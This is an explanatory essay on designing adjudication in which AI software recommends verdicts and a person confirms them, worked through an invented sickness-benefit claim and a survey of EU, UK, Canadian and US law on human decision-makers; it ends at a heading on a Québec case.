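# Human confirmation of AI verdicts: how to design adjudication in which the AI recommends and a person decides

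## What it means for an AI to recommend and not decide

Adjudication means deciding a case by applying rules to evidence. It is done by judges and arbitrators, but also by benefits officials, insurance claims handlers and managers who hear grievances at work. The verdict is the outcome, such as a judgment, an award or a refusal of benefit. Some adjudicating bodies now use artificial intelligence (AI) for tasks such as sorting incoming cases, summarising files and drafting rulings, while assuring the public that a person still decides. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) told Congress that a person still decides every disability claim, according to FedScoop's *VA's AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns*.

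The assurance that an AI only recommends can cover very different arrangements. A more exact rule is that an AI component may recommend a verdict, or recommend that someone look at a verdict again, but may never override a human verdict or make a verdict final. Canada has adopted part of this rule in its federal directive on automated decisions, which reserves the final decision for a person at the two highest impact levels, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes. Whether an office follows the rule depends on what counts as deciding, which is easier to see in a single case.

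### One claim, from intake to appeal

Joan Hallam, an invented claimant, packs boxes in a warehouse and has injured her back. She applies for a sickness benefit, which requires that her health prevent her from doing her job and that her savings be below 10,000. Her bank account holds 12,400, but 5,000 of that belongs to her mother, and Joan encloses a letter to show it. The scheme does not count money held for someone else, so her savings are 7,400 and she qualifies.

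*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021) explains that administrative law treats a decision as a process that starts before someone says yes or no and has consequences afterwards. Joan's claim passes through eight stages, and each could involve an AI component.

At intake, the office registers the claim and assigns it a category. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a tool at this stage for one of its sickness benefits. The tool takes the condition a claimant types and finds the closest entry on a central list, and a second automated step registers the claim. An agent then reviews the case and decides. The Independent's *DWP reveals how it is using AI to make decisions on benefits* gives the department's figure of 87 per cent correct matches. The first version, used from 2020 to 2024, matched 35 per cent correctly, and agents had to correct the rest. A wrong match doesn't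 decide the claim, but it can lead the office to look for the wrong medical evidence.

**Gathering of evidence.** Software can request records, extract figures from bank statements and summarise the file. Automating this stage is tempting because 80 per cent of the VA's 600,000 pending claims were waiting there at the time of the hearing that FedScoop covered. It is also the most dangerous stage for Joan. If the summary gives the balance of 12,400 but leaves out the letter, anyone who works from it will judge a different case from the one she submitted, even though no one decided that they should.

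In the assessment stage, a person or an AI component applies each condition to the evidence. An AI component might produce a finding ("savings above the limit") or a score. It might also detect that Joan declared 7,400 while the bank statement shows 12,400. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, gives nearly the same example, in which a welfare system should recognise conflicting income records and pass the case to a person. The briefing also warns against assuming that this will happen, because a system with no explicit mechanism for handing over a case may continue processing it.

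The AI component drafts a refusal in Joan's case, with reasons. This draft is a recommendation, meaning an AI output that proposes a verdict or finding and has no effect until a person adopts it. Joan has lost nothing yet, but the official who opens her file now starts from the AI's proposed answer.

**Decision.** The official, Mr Pryce, reads the bundle, finds the letter and awards the benefit. He thus overrides the recommendation, meaning that he replaces it with a different outcome. He may do this as often as he likes, but the software would break the rule if it turned his award back into a refusal.

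Joan, the claimant, receives a letter with the outcome and the reasons for it. A language model could write the letter, but it might then give reasons that were not Pryce's. If he had refused her claim, she would have needed his actual reasons to judge whether an appeal was worthwhile. FedScoop reported that the VA's inspector general found 8,000 automated pension decisions or letters that omitted favourable findings and had incomplete evidence summaries.

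To finalise a verdict is to give it effect, so that it binds or the office carries it out unless someone appeals. Ordinary payment software does the mechanical part, which is fine as long as Pryce's decision triggers it. An AI check can come just before this point. Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) reports that US states are buying systems that scan food-stamp applications for possible mistakes before benefits go out. In Joan's case, such a check could ask Pryce for a re-evaluation, a fresh look by a person at a verdict already reached, whether or not it has taken effect. If the request also freezes her payment, and nobody has to answer it by a fixed date, Joan is without money just as she would be after a refusal.

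If Pryce had refused the claim, Joan could have appealed to an independent referee. The software can do all the same jobs in an appeal, including drafting the ruling, and Nevada has built a tool that does so for unemployment benefits. An appeal of this kind needs its own safeguard, or a claimant can lose twice because of the same omitted letter.

That safeguard is the confirmation step, where a named person, the reviewer, must decide before anyone or anything can finalise the verdict. In Joan's first-instance claim, the confirmation step is the decision stage and Pryce is the reviewer. The earlier stages still matter to him because he can confirm or override the verdict based only on the material that reaches him.

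### The strict form, the looser form and their neighbours

In the strict form of the rule, a person decides first. Pryce reads Joan's file without seeing a proposed verdict and records his award. The AI component then takes a checking role, comparing his verdict with the file, and can at most request re-evaluation. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* describes a trial that comes close to this, in which a model selects Universal Credit claims for review and staff decide what, if anything, should change. Selection itself burdens claimants. According to research by the Administrative Fairness Lab, 21 per cent of reviews find a payment error, so roughly four in five put a claimant through an inquiry that finds none.

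The looser form reverses the order, so the AI component proposes a verdict and a person must confirm it before it counts. This is the drafting role. Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) describes this process in Nevada. The agency holds the hearing by video and transcribes it. The software then compares the transcript with earlier cases and with state and federal law, and recommends a decision. The referee verifies the findings and the cited law before issuing the final decision.

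Such a design relies heavily on the referee. According to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, the tool takes five minutes to produce a ruling and human review adds 10 to 30 minutes, while a ruling without AI takes anywhere from 10 minutes to several hours. The simplest appeals may therefore take longer than before, and the time saved on the others depends on how quickly the referee reviews the ruling. The contract requires the tool to produce rulings that state workers judge correct nine times out of ten. A tool could meet that standard and still be wrong in one appeal out of ten, and the referee would have to catch those errors.

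Two other arrangements look similar from outside. In one, a person monitors the system and can step in. In the other, the AI verdict takes effect and a person becomes available if the claimant appeals. Writers use several terms for the person's role. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes someone who approves every decision as "in the loop", someone who watches and steps in only for exceptions as "on the loop", and someone who sets the goals and looks at overall results as "over the loop". *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) adds "out of the loop" for a system designed to run without direct human input, and "human in command" for people who decide only its high-level functioning.

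The loop metaphors don't clearly separate one position from the next. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, replace them with a causal test. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default, but the person could prevent, change or override one. They call the first a gate and the second a switch. A designer can apply the test by asking what happens to Joan if no official acts.

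| Arrangement | What the AI component does | What the person does | If no official acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict form | Compares a human verdict with the file; may ask for re-evaluation | Decides first | Joan's claim stays open; once Pryce has decided, his verdict stands |
| Looser form | Drafts a verdict | Confirms or overrides it | The claim stays open |
| Monitoring | Issues the verdict | Watches, and may step in | The AI verdict takes effect |
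| Appeal only | Issues the verdict | Hears an appeal if Joan brings one | The AI verdict takes effect |

Only the strict and looser forms satisfy the rule. Monitoring includes sampling, where staff look at a selection of verdicts afterwards. The EDPS accepts sampling as necessary in practice for high-volume work, but points out that the harm may already have happened and that errors outside the sample may go unnoticed. Appeal-only review leaves the claimant to spot the error, understand it and act in time.

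A check can pass the causal test and still be poor. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output without enough checking, or to miss what the automation did not flag. Pryce might accept the figure of 12,400 without checking it, or never look for a letter that the summary leaves out. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (Kazim and Tomlinson, 2023) treats this bias as a well-documented risk of government systems that are only partly automated.

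Rubber-stamping means approving recommendations without really examining the case. Misplaced trust can cause it, but an official with no time to read the file may also approve a recommendation he doubts. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, mentions lack of time, context or skills among the causes, as well as the wish to reduce one's own responsibility by following the computer's advice.

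### Three hard cases

**A verdict that takes effect unless someone objects within 48 hours** breaks the rule, because the person only monitors it. Suppose the software refuses Joan's claim, the refusal appears on Pryce's screen, and it goes out after two days if he does nothing. The office may well call this human approval, but the refusal doesn't depend on Pryce's agreement, even if he reads it carefully and lets it pass. Baum and Laux quote an older scale of automation that puts approval and veto at adjacent levels. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion "if the human approves", and at level 6 the human has "a restricted time to veto". They argue that the step between the two is a change of kind, from gate to switch. Pryce's monitoring has some value because he might stop a bad refusal, but when he is ill or has four hundred others to read, Joan's refusal goes out whether or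 not he has read it.

Reversing the default fixes this, because a claim still undecided after 48 hours then stays open or moves to another reviewer. The drawback is that a previously invisible backlog becomes visible. A supervisor who releases two hundred refusals with one signature is a harder case. If the batch cannot go out without the signature, the signature is causally necessary, but the confirmation step requires someone to decide Joan's claim, and it is doubtful that anyone has.

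The software rates Joan "probably ineligible", but Pryce, the clerk, has full authority to disagree, and nothing happens until he decides. This structure is sound, yet he has followed the score in every case for two years. Baum and Laux hold that a person who clicks "approve" without genuine judgment provides no oversight, even if the click is required. The EDPS uses the term "quasi-automation" for human decisions made under the influence of a system's recommendations. It advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on such recommendations to presume that the process is automated and to oversee it accordingly. The law is less settled. Under EU guidelines quoted in *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), an organisation cannot escape the rules on automated decisions by fabricating human involvement, but *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that a formal human presence may be enough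 to avoid the UK's safeguards.

A clerk who always agrees with the score may still be checking it, though, because a diligent clerk would always agree with a score that was always right. We need to know what Pryce does when the score is wrong, and whether disagreeing has any downside for him. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines Avola, a Dutch tool that applies codified welfare law to a claim and leaves the final decision to a caseworker. A workshop participant from a civil-society organisation pointed out that the city's public register could not show the conditions under which caseworkers make that decision, such as whether they are short of time or must write a justification for quality-control staff whenever they depart from the tool. No caseworkers attended the workshop, so this concern is not evidence of how they behave. But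 an office can check whether disagreeing takes more work than agreeing. If disagreeing takes a written report and agreeing takes one click, the clerk is less free to ignore the score than the procedure implies.

**The AI that closes cases only in the claimant's favour.** Software awards the benefit in clear cases and sends the rest to Pryce. This too breaks the rule, because an award is a verdict and no person confirmed it. The argument for tolerating it is that a wrong refusal can leave someone without food or rent. *AllotNet* (2026), a proposal for distributing humanitarian aid, has a similar one-sided rule, under which the system may build a queue for human review but "may not reject anyone on its own". That wording does not rule out automatic awards, although the design leaves the judging to a person.

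For a simple benefit, the exception may be reasonable, provided the office admits that it automates its awards. But it does not extend to many other decisions. An award at a reduced rate is also a partial refusal, so it needs a reviewer. In a court or an arbitration, a verdict for one party is a verdict against the other, so neither kind can be automated harmlessly. Automating the clear awards also affects how the remaining claims are reviewed. Pryce knows that the software did not approve any of the files on his desk, so Joan's file reaches him with an implied unfavourable recommendation. The office could weaken that signal by also sending him some of the clear cases, unmarked.

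## Reasons for reserving the final decision for a person, and the objections

The case for automatic awards is that the claimant gets her money sooner and has nothing to complain about. Anyone who accepts that has to explain why a refusal, or a court judgment, should wait for a person. The four main arguments for waiting rest on different premises, and better software would weaken only some of them.

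### Being heard by the person who decides

Joan, the claimant whose savings looked too high, has a right to put her case before the office refuses her. That right requires someone to read her letter with an open mind and to have the power to change the verdict if she persuades them. If software has already settled the verdict, nothing she tells Pryce can change it. So the person who hears her must also decide her case.

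Sir Geoffrey Vos, who headed civil justice in England and Wales as Master of the Rolls, thinks an AI can probably never be the "independent and impartial tribunal" that the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees, though he admits that others disagree (*John Lehane Memorial Lecture*, 2026).

The same lecture contains an objection. Vos expects that a judge who receives 1,000 machine-made decisions will end up approving them, because there won't be enough time or money to do anything else. Nobody has really heard the parties in those cases. Likewise, if Pryce reads only a summary that omits the letter, he hasn't heard Joan, and she might do better with software that had read the whole file. The argument therefore supports the strict form, in which Pryce decides first, much more strongly than the looser one.

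Hearing people also takes time, and delay is itself an injustice. Vos (2025), in *What a difference a year makes*, remarks that nobody can really tell him why an AI should not assess damages for personal injury. The software would need a couple of minutes, while the wait for a judge might be two years. An injured person who has to pay for care meanwhile could reasonably prefer the software.

Often most of the delay comes before the decision, which partly answers this objection. Most claims in the VA's backlog were waiting for evidence, and the rule lets an office automate evidence gathering as much as it likes. But where claims are waiting for the reviewer, the rule makes claimants wait weeks or months longer, and its defenders should say how long a wait they would accept.

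### Someone to answer for the verdict

Whoever refuses Joan exercises power over her, so they owe her reasons and should face consequences if those reasons are bad. Software can't owe anyone reasons or be disciplined, so a person must take responsibility for the verdict. The Standard's *AI useful to courts, but must never replace human judges*, a Kenyan opinion piece, makes this point by contrasting a judge, who signs a ruling and takes responsibility for it, with an algorithm that "produces an output and moves on".

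This shows only that some person must answer for the verdict, and that person could be the head of the agency or the minister who approved the purchase. To conclude that Pryce must answer for it, we also need the premise that he controlled this particular verdict, and that premise is often false.

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which people misattribute responsibility to someone who had little control over an automated system's behaviour. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, summarises the moral version as protecting the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator. If Pryce has three minutes per file and the summaries leave out enclosed letters, his signature makes him the obvious person to blame for a fault he neither caused nor had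 time to find.

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, describes how Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system produced a false match. The three companies behind the system blamed the officers who had used it. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and his commanding officer. Yet the chief himself had put the system's error rate at 96 per cent, and he and the vendors had chosen to deploy it.

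Green's larger complaint is that human approval can legitimise a bad system. He surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven demand that human involvement be "meaningful". He argues that all three approaches assume people can catch the algorithm's mistakes, which they mostly cannot. If he is right, the policies reassure the public without protecting it, and they let agencies adopt tools they could not otherwise defend.

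Green's best example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let sentencing judges consult COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court had doubts about the score's accuracy and fairness, and relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that the score has no use if it may only support a sentence the judge would have passed anyway, and that the court's doubts still apply if it does change sentences.

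I would not read this as a case for letting algorithms decide alone, and Green explicitly rejects that conclusion.

Green proposes instead that an agency justify the algorithm in writing, produce evidence that the planned human oversight works, and obtain public approval before using either. These demands are compatible with the rule that a person makes the final decision, which sets a minimum, but under them an agency could not cite the rule as proof that its system is safe. Most of Green's evidence concerns risk scores, facial recognition and older decision aids, so separate evidence is needed on how well people review drafts from current language models.

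### Errors that repeat

One argument for having a person decide each case is that human errors are less likely to fall on the same group every time. An AI component treats similar cases alike, so a mistake in its method affects every case of that kind. Officials make different mistakes, so a claimant who is unlucky with one may do better with another.

An invented example shows both the force of the argument and its limits. Suppose an office decides 20,000 claims a year, and its officials get 5 per cent wrong, or 1,000 claims of all kinds. Software replaces them and makes only one kind of mistake, which is to count money held for someone else as the claimant's own. It gets all 400 claims that involve such money wrong. The overall error rate has fallen from 5 per cent to 2 per cent, but the chance of a wrong verdict for someone in Joan's position has risen from 5 per cent to 100 per cent.

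The obvious objection is that 400 errors are better than 1,000. The 400 are also easier to put right, because one correction to the software fixes the cause and a search for the relevant accounts identifies the people affected, while the officials' 1,000 errors have to be found one by one. This objection assumes that the software is consistent, and UChicago News' *How do AI 'judges' compare to human ones?* reports some evidence that language models are. Eric Posner, a law professor, tested them against human judges on a complex problem about which jurisdiction's law applied. The judges reached inconsistent outcomes and sometimes made factual or legal errors, while the models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes. But the test used set problems, and a model that applies the law perfectly will still refuse Joan if the summary it is given omits her letter.

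Human errors are also less scattered than the argument requires. Green cites research in which judges treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Officials who share a prejudice or follow the same badly written manual can repeat a mistake as consistently as software does.

Auditing a sample of cases can catch a mistake that software repeats, so repetition doesn't show that a person must confirm every verdict. In the invented office, a random sample of 200 files would contain about four of the mishandled claims, and a careful auditor would very probably find the fault. Sampling works badly for rare circumstances. If only ten claimants a year were affected, the same sample would miss all of them about nine times in ten. The argument for examining every case is therefore strongest for people with unusual circumstances, provided that the reviewer works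 from the original evidence and doesn't repeat the software's mistake.

### Facts that have no field

Nobody who designs a form can foresee every fact that will matter, and software built around the form uses only what its fields contain. A person who reads the file can notice other facts and see why they matter, so a person should decide. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that automated decisions often rely on quantifiable data and exclude qualitative data, and that this changes the nature of the decision, as when only a bank balance is used to judge whether someone can afford to live.

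The second premise is weaker than it used to be, because a language model can read Joan's letter without needing a field for it. The premise still holds for scoring tools and for models that receive only extracted figures, though an office could fix the second case by giving the model the whole file. Even then, the model would miss anything that never reached the file, such as a claimant's obvious confusion at an interview, which Pryce would notice only if he met her.

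Some defenders of human judgment appeal to something less tangible than a missing fact. In *I would rather be judged by a robot*, Downes (2026) comments on an article in which Zoe McCallum prefers AI judges for their steadiness. He accepts that humans are more biased, but thinks people sense differences between cases that they can't name or explain. That may be true, but it is hard to reconcile with the demand that someone answer for the verdict. If Pryce refuses Joan because of something he can't name, he can't put it in her letter and she can't challenge it.

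Posner's other experiment raises the same difficulty. Judges considered a war crimes case in which the defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic, and this slightly influenced their decisions. It did not affect the models' decisions. Whether the judges noticed something relevant or were biased depends on whether the law makes sympathy relevant. Sympathy is irrelevant to applying a savings limit of 10,000, but it might well be relevant to deciding whether to waive a debt for hardship. Posner doubts that rigid application of rules makes a good judge, since law students show the same rigidity.

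A more practical objection is that putting a person next to the software may not add the person's strengths to it. Crootof, Kaminski and Price, in *Humans in the Loop* (2023), call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers see that an algorithm lacks some ability, add a human who has it, and assume the problem is solved. A summary of *Humans in the Loop* says that the combination can have the weaknesses of both and create new kinds of error, as when a self-driving car hands control to its driver moments before a crash. In a benefits office, the hurried reviewer may repeat the software's omission and add an inconsistency of his own. Green reports that people give more weight to whatever an algorithm emphasises, so a prominent figure of 12,400 could make Pryce less likely to look for the letter.

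Crootof and her co-authors conclude that lawmakers should regulate the whole system of human and machine. For the designer, this means that Pryce's ability to notice things is of little use unless the office gives him the file, enough time and a reason to look.

### AI for routine cases, and the case against it

Vos would let AI decide some cases outright. Montgomery (2023), in *AI machines 'could soon make legally binding decisions' in UK*, reported his suggestion that AI might at first make very minor decisions, always with the option of an appeal to a human judge. Vos (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary*, goes further and predicts that dedicated programs will decide many routine cases as reliably as human judges do. His example is personal injury damages, which a French group of lawyers considers largely mechanical to assess once the software has the relevant recent judgments.

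He says parties should give up a human judicial decision only with fully informed consent, and only after legislation that follows a careful debate. The government may use AI to decide the amount of a pension, he argues, but a final judicial decision is a citizen's last chance to challenge the government's decision. On this view, software could refuse Joan's claim as long as a human judge could hear her appeal.

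That conflicts directly with the rule, and the disagreement depends on who appeals, because a refusal is final for everyone who doesn't. Green points out that many people lack the means or knowledge to ask for a human review afterwards. A design that depends on appeals works better for a building company with a lawyer than for a warehouse packer who has a bad back and no lawyer.

Consent has a similar weakness. Vos observes that eBay decides 60 million disputes a year, reportedly 90 per cent of them without human intervention, and that users accept this. But an eBay buyer usually risks only the price of a purchase. A claimant who can have a free verdict from software today or a human one in two years may choose the software only because she can't wait. A court or agency that is responsible for the delay is also partly responsible for her choice. Commercial parties who agree to an AI arbitrator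 in advance can refuse much more easily.

Plans of this sort can also be scaled back before they are put into practice. Crootof (2019), in *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological–Legal Lock-In*, described an Estonian team that was designing an AI to decide claims of up to €7,000, with appeal to a human judge. The Standard's account of Estonia in 2026 describes a more limited use, in which semi-automated systems can generate payment orders in small claims and human oversight remains.

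Lord Sumption, a retired justice of the UK Supreme Court, accepts AI as a tool for summarising large volumes of material but would never let it replace the judge. Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges* reports his view that judging can't be reduced to "mere analytical logic", because impressions and moral and emotional responses matter too. He adds that people will not accept adverse decisions from a machine as readily as from a human being.

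This last claim is a prediction about attitudes, and Vos predicts nearly the opposite of younger people, who he thinks see no need for ageing humans in dusty courtrooms. Green cites studies from 2018 in which people considered algorithmic decisions less fair and trustworthy than human ones. These support Sumption, but attitudes may have changed since. Acceptance is an uncertain guide anyway because, as Green worries, people can accept a bad system just because a judge's name is on it.

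### If the AI made no mistakes

If software always reached the verdict that the law and the true facts required, the argument from repeated errors would no longer apply. Neither would the argument from missing facts, at least where the law has one right answer. One of Vos's reasons for hesitation would also disappear, since he worries that a court's wrong decision usually can't be corrected after an appeal. The objection from delay would become stronger, because waiting for a reviewer would no longer improve accuracy.

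A weaker demand for someone to answer would remain. Joan would still be entitled to reasons, and someone would have to defend the use of the software. But the head of the agency could do that for all the claims together, so the argument would not require Pryce to confirm each one.

Other reasons don't depend on error. Chakravarti, a professor of government who studies juries, argues that jurors' doubt is part of what makes a conviction legitimate. They must face the possibility of punishing an innocent person, and by convicting they show that they are willing to be accountable for the punishment. Even software that was never wrong would not do this for them. The argument is persuasive for a criminal trial but much less so for a savings limit, because few people would want Pryce to go through moral doubt before subtracting 5,000 from 12,400.

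Another such reason from Vos is that law develops as human thinking does. An AI verdict reflects what was known at one point in time, and people who stop deciding cases may lose the ability to question or even check what the software proposes. The thought experiment itself depends on that ability, because we can know that the AI makes no mistakes only if someone can check its verdicts. Keeping the ability requires enough people who still decide cases unaided, but not a person in every case.

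For some verdicts, it isn't clear what a perfect AI would be. Two conscientious judges may pass different sentences on the same offender without either making an error. When the law leaves a choice, accuracy can't settle whether a person or an AI should make it. The case for reserving the final decision for a person is therefore strongest in sentencing, child custody and similar decisions. For routine benefit claims, it depends largely on how often the software is wrong and whether reviewers catch the errors, so an office that reserves these decisions for a person should be prepared to measure both.

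### A person for adverse verdicts only

Under the asymmetric compromise, favourable verdicts take effect automatically as a general rule, and only adverse verdicts need a person. Sumption's remark about adverse decisions partly supports it, although he wants human judges for favourable decisions too. Of the four arguments, the one about being heard fits the compromise best, because a claimant who receives everything she asked for has little reason to insist that someone should have listened to her first.

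Delay is a better reason to treat awards and refusals differently. Suppose an office reviews 100 draft awards and 100 draft refusals, two in each group are wrong, and review adds three weeks. Among the awards, 98 people who qualify wait three more weeks for their money so that a reviewer can try to stop two wrong payments. Among the refusals, 98 people who don't qualify wait three more weeks for bad news, and the two who do qualify have a chance of being paid. Review therefore harms claimants far more, and helps them far less, when the draft is in their favour.

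The weak point is that a favourable verdict can turn into an adverse one. If the software wrongly awards Joan's neighbour a benefit, the office may discover the error a year later and demand the money back after she has spent it. She had no reason to appeal, so nobody was looking for the error. The software can also repeat wrong awards as easily as wrong refusals, particularly once applicants learn which wording it accepts, and the office has to answer to taxpayers for those payments.

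The compromise is therefore easiest to defend when the claimant gets a full award, there is no opposing party, and the office checks a sample of its automatic awards and doesn't reclaim money from people who answered its questions honestly. Without that last protection, some claimants would get a quick award and then a debt that no person had considered before it arose.

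## What the law requires of the human decision-maker

California already has a version of the asymmetric compromise. Under SB 1120, a 2024 statute, a health insurer may let software approve treatment, but only a licensed professional may refuse it as medically unnecessary. Most laws on automated decisions treat approvals and refusals alike. Their requirements depend on whether a person took part in the decision, and a signature isn't always enough to show that someone did.

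The first question is whether the governing law requires a human decision-maker for this kind of verdict, and often it doesn't. Where it does, the harder task is to show that what the person did amounted to deciding. Statutes describe only in outline what counts as deciding. Two judgments from 2026, one from Québec and one from Johannesburg, show how judges look for evidence of a human decision in a signed text.

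### When a score is already the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, protects people from decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly serious way. A refusal of benefit has legal effects. Since a December 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, an office cannot safely assume that the article stops applying as soon as an official signs.

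The case, C-634/21, concerned SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A bank refused a loan to an applicant, identified only as OQ, after SCHUFA had supplied a score. OQ asked how SCHUFA had calculated it. The company outlined its method but kept the weightings secret, and argued that its customers made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to lend. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The Court wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score, and the bank wouldn't be able to.

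Pryce, the benefits official, has agreed with every "probably ineligible" rating for two years. On the SCHUFA reasoning, his power to disagree isn't enough, because the test is how far his verdicts depend on the rating. Perfect agreement doesn't prove dependence, but the office would need other evidence that he reached his own view, such as letters he asked for or sums he redid. The Court gave no percentage at which dependence becomes too great, and its case involved two separate organisations, so how the ruling applies to a score and an official inside the same office is open to argument.

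Under the EU guidelines that forbid organisations to fabricate human involvement, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If Pryce sees only a summary that omits the letter from Joan, the claimant, he hasn't considered all the relevant data, however long he spends on it. The organisation should also record in its data protection impact assessment how much human involvement there is and at what stage.

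Article 22 allows a solely automated decision if a contract makes it necessary, if legislation authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person affected explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, that person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the outcome. EU data protection law thus sometimes allows a human reviewer to become involved only after the verdict, an appeal-only arrangement that the stricter rule excludes.

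### What the AI Act adds in December 2027

The EU's AI Act regulates the system as well as the decision. It imposes duties on "high-risk" systems, and Annex III lists the uses that qualify as high-risk. Point 8 covers systems that help a court research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to the facts, and systems used similarly in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration. Other points cover eligibility for public benefits and decisions to dismiss workers. Health insurance appears only for risk assessment and pricing, so software that recommends refusing a claim isn't obviously on the list. The duties for Annex III systems were due to apply from August 2026, but a 2026 amending regulation, the Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027.

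Article 14 requires providers to build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard, override or reverse it. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

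Article 14 of the EU AI Act mostly concerns what the human overseer can do. It generally requires two people to confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, before anyone acts on it. For other systems, it doesn't require a person to decide before the verdict takes effect, so a benefits office could comply by letting refusals go out while a well-trained official watches and can step in. Recital 61 comes closest to reserving the verdict for a person, stating that in courts "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". But recitals help judges interpret the articles of an EU law and create no duties themselves. A court that wants to guarantee a human verdict needs another rule, usually from its country's constitution or procedural code.

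Article 6(3)(c) can take a system out of the high-risk class if the system only detects decision-making patterns, or deviations from earlier ones, and isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. The recitals give the example of a tool that flags where a teacher has departed from her usual grading. On its face, this favors the strict form of the checking role over the drafting role, because Pryce decides first and the software may only prompt him to look again.

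The exemption is less useful than it looks, because the Act always treats an Annex III system that profiles people as high-risk. Profiling includes the automated evaluation of someone's health or economic situation, so a checker that reads Joan's bank statement to see whether Pryce got her savings right is probably profiling her. A tool that looked only for odd patterns in Pryce's verdicts would have a better claim to the exemption, although evaluating his work can also be profiling. But it would help Joan much less, because a refusal that overlooks a letter can still fit the usual pattern. A provider that relies on the exemption must document why it applies.

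### "Meaningful human involvement" in the UK

The UK replaced its version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since 5 February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying that test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. The statute doesn't define meaningful involvement any further, but Article 22D lets a minister specify by regulation that certain kinds of case do or don't have it.

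The new articles also narrow the old prohibition. In general, an organisation may now take significant decisions by software alone, but Article 22C requires it to give the person information about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Article 22B keeps stricter rules for sensitive data such as health records. Joan's claim depends on her back injury, so a UK office that automated it fully would need her explicit consent, or a contractual or legal basis combined with a substantial public interest.

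*Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) is draft guidance on these articles from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. The ICO published it on 31 March 2026 and was still consulting on it in mid-June. The draft covers human intervention as a safeguard for decisions that are already automated, and treats whether a decision is automated as a separate question. Offices tend to confuse the two. An official who answers complaints about automated refusals provides a safeguard, but the refusals are still automated decisions.

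The ICO's earlier guidance on AI gives the clearest account of what makes human involvement meaningful. Reviewers have to check the system's recommendation actively, not apply it routinely. They need real influence on the outcome, including the authority and competence to override the system, and they should weigh its recommendation against all the input data and any other relevant factors. The ICO intends its new draft guidance to inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, so an office that designs its review process around the draft should expect to revisit that design.

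### When North American law requires a person

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to have a person make the final decision when the likely impact is high. A department completes a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places the system at one of four levels. Level I decisions have little or no impact, and their effects are brief and reversible. Level II decisions have a moderate impact that is probably reversible. The impact is high and hard to reverse at level III, and very high and irreversible at level IV. Software may decide alone at levels I and II. At levels III and IV, people must intervene at specific points in the process, and a person must make the final decision.

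The questionnaire rates the whole system, so a claimant with unusual needs gets no extra protection. A department could plausibly put Joan's benefit at level II because she can appeal and a later award can be backdated. But if she can't pay her rent in the meantime, the effects on her are at level III. A department that wants to automate also has a reason to answer the questions optimistically.

The United States has no general federal rule of this kind, and its courts and states have taken different approaches. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let sentencing judges consult the COMPAS risk score, but with conditions. A judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give reasons that support the sentence independently of it. The report containing the score must warn the judge about the score's limits, including that the developer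 keeps the method secret, that the score describes groups and not individuals, and that some studies have raised questions about how it classifies minority offenders. The judge is therefore better informed about the tool, but no one has to check afterwards whether the score influenced the sentence, and a judge who writes the independent reasons after seeing the score may not know whether it did.

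SB 1120 is stricter about who decides and what they must consider. Only a licensed physician or other licensed professional who is competent in the clinical issues may refuse, delay or change treatment on grounds of medical necessity. That professional must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. The software may not rely solely on data about groups of patients. Californian law already required insurers to tell the treating doctor which professional was responsible for a denial. Of all the rules in this section, this one comes closest to requiring a substantive confirmation step, since it specifies who must decide, what they must consider and which actions must wait for their decision.

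California added a law in September 2026 against firing workers on an AI's decision alone. The word "alone" raises the same difficulty as "solely" in the GDPR, because an employer can always put a manager's name on the decision, and somebody then has to work out what the manager did.

### Québec: an award that rested on invented authorities

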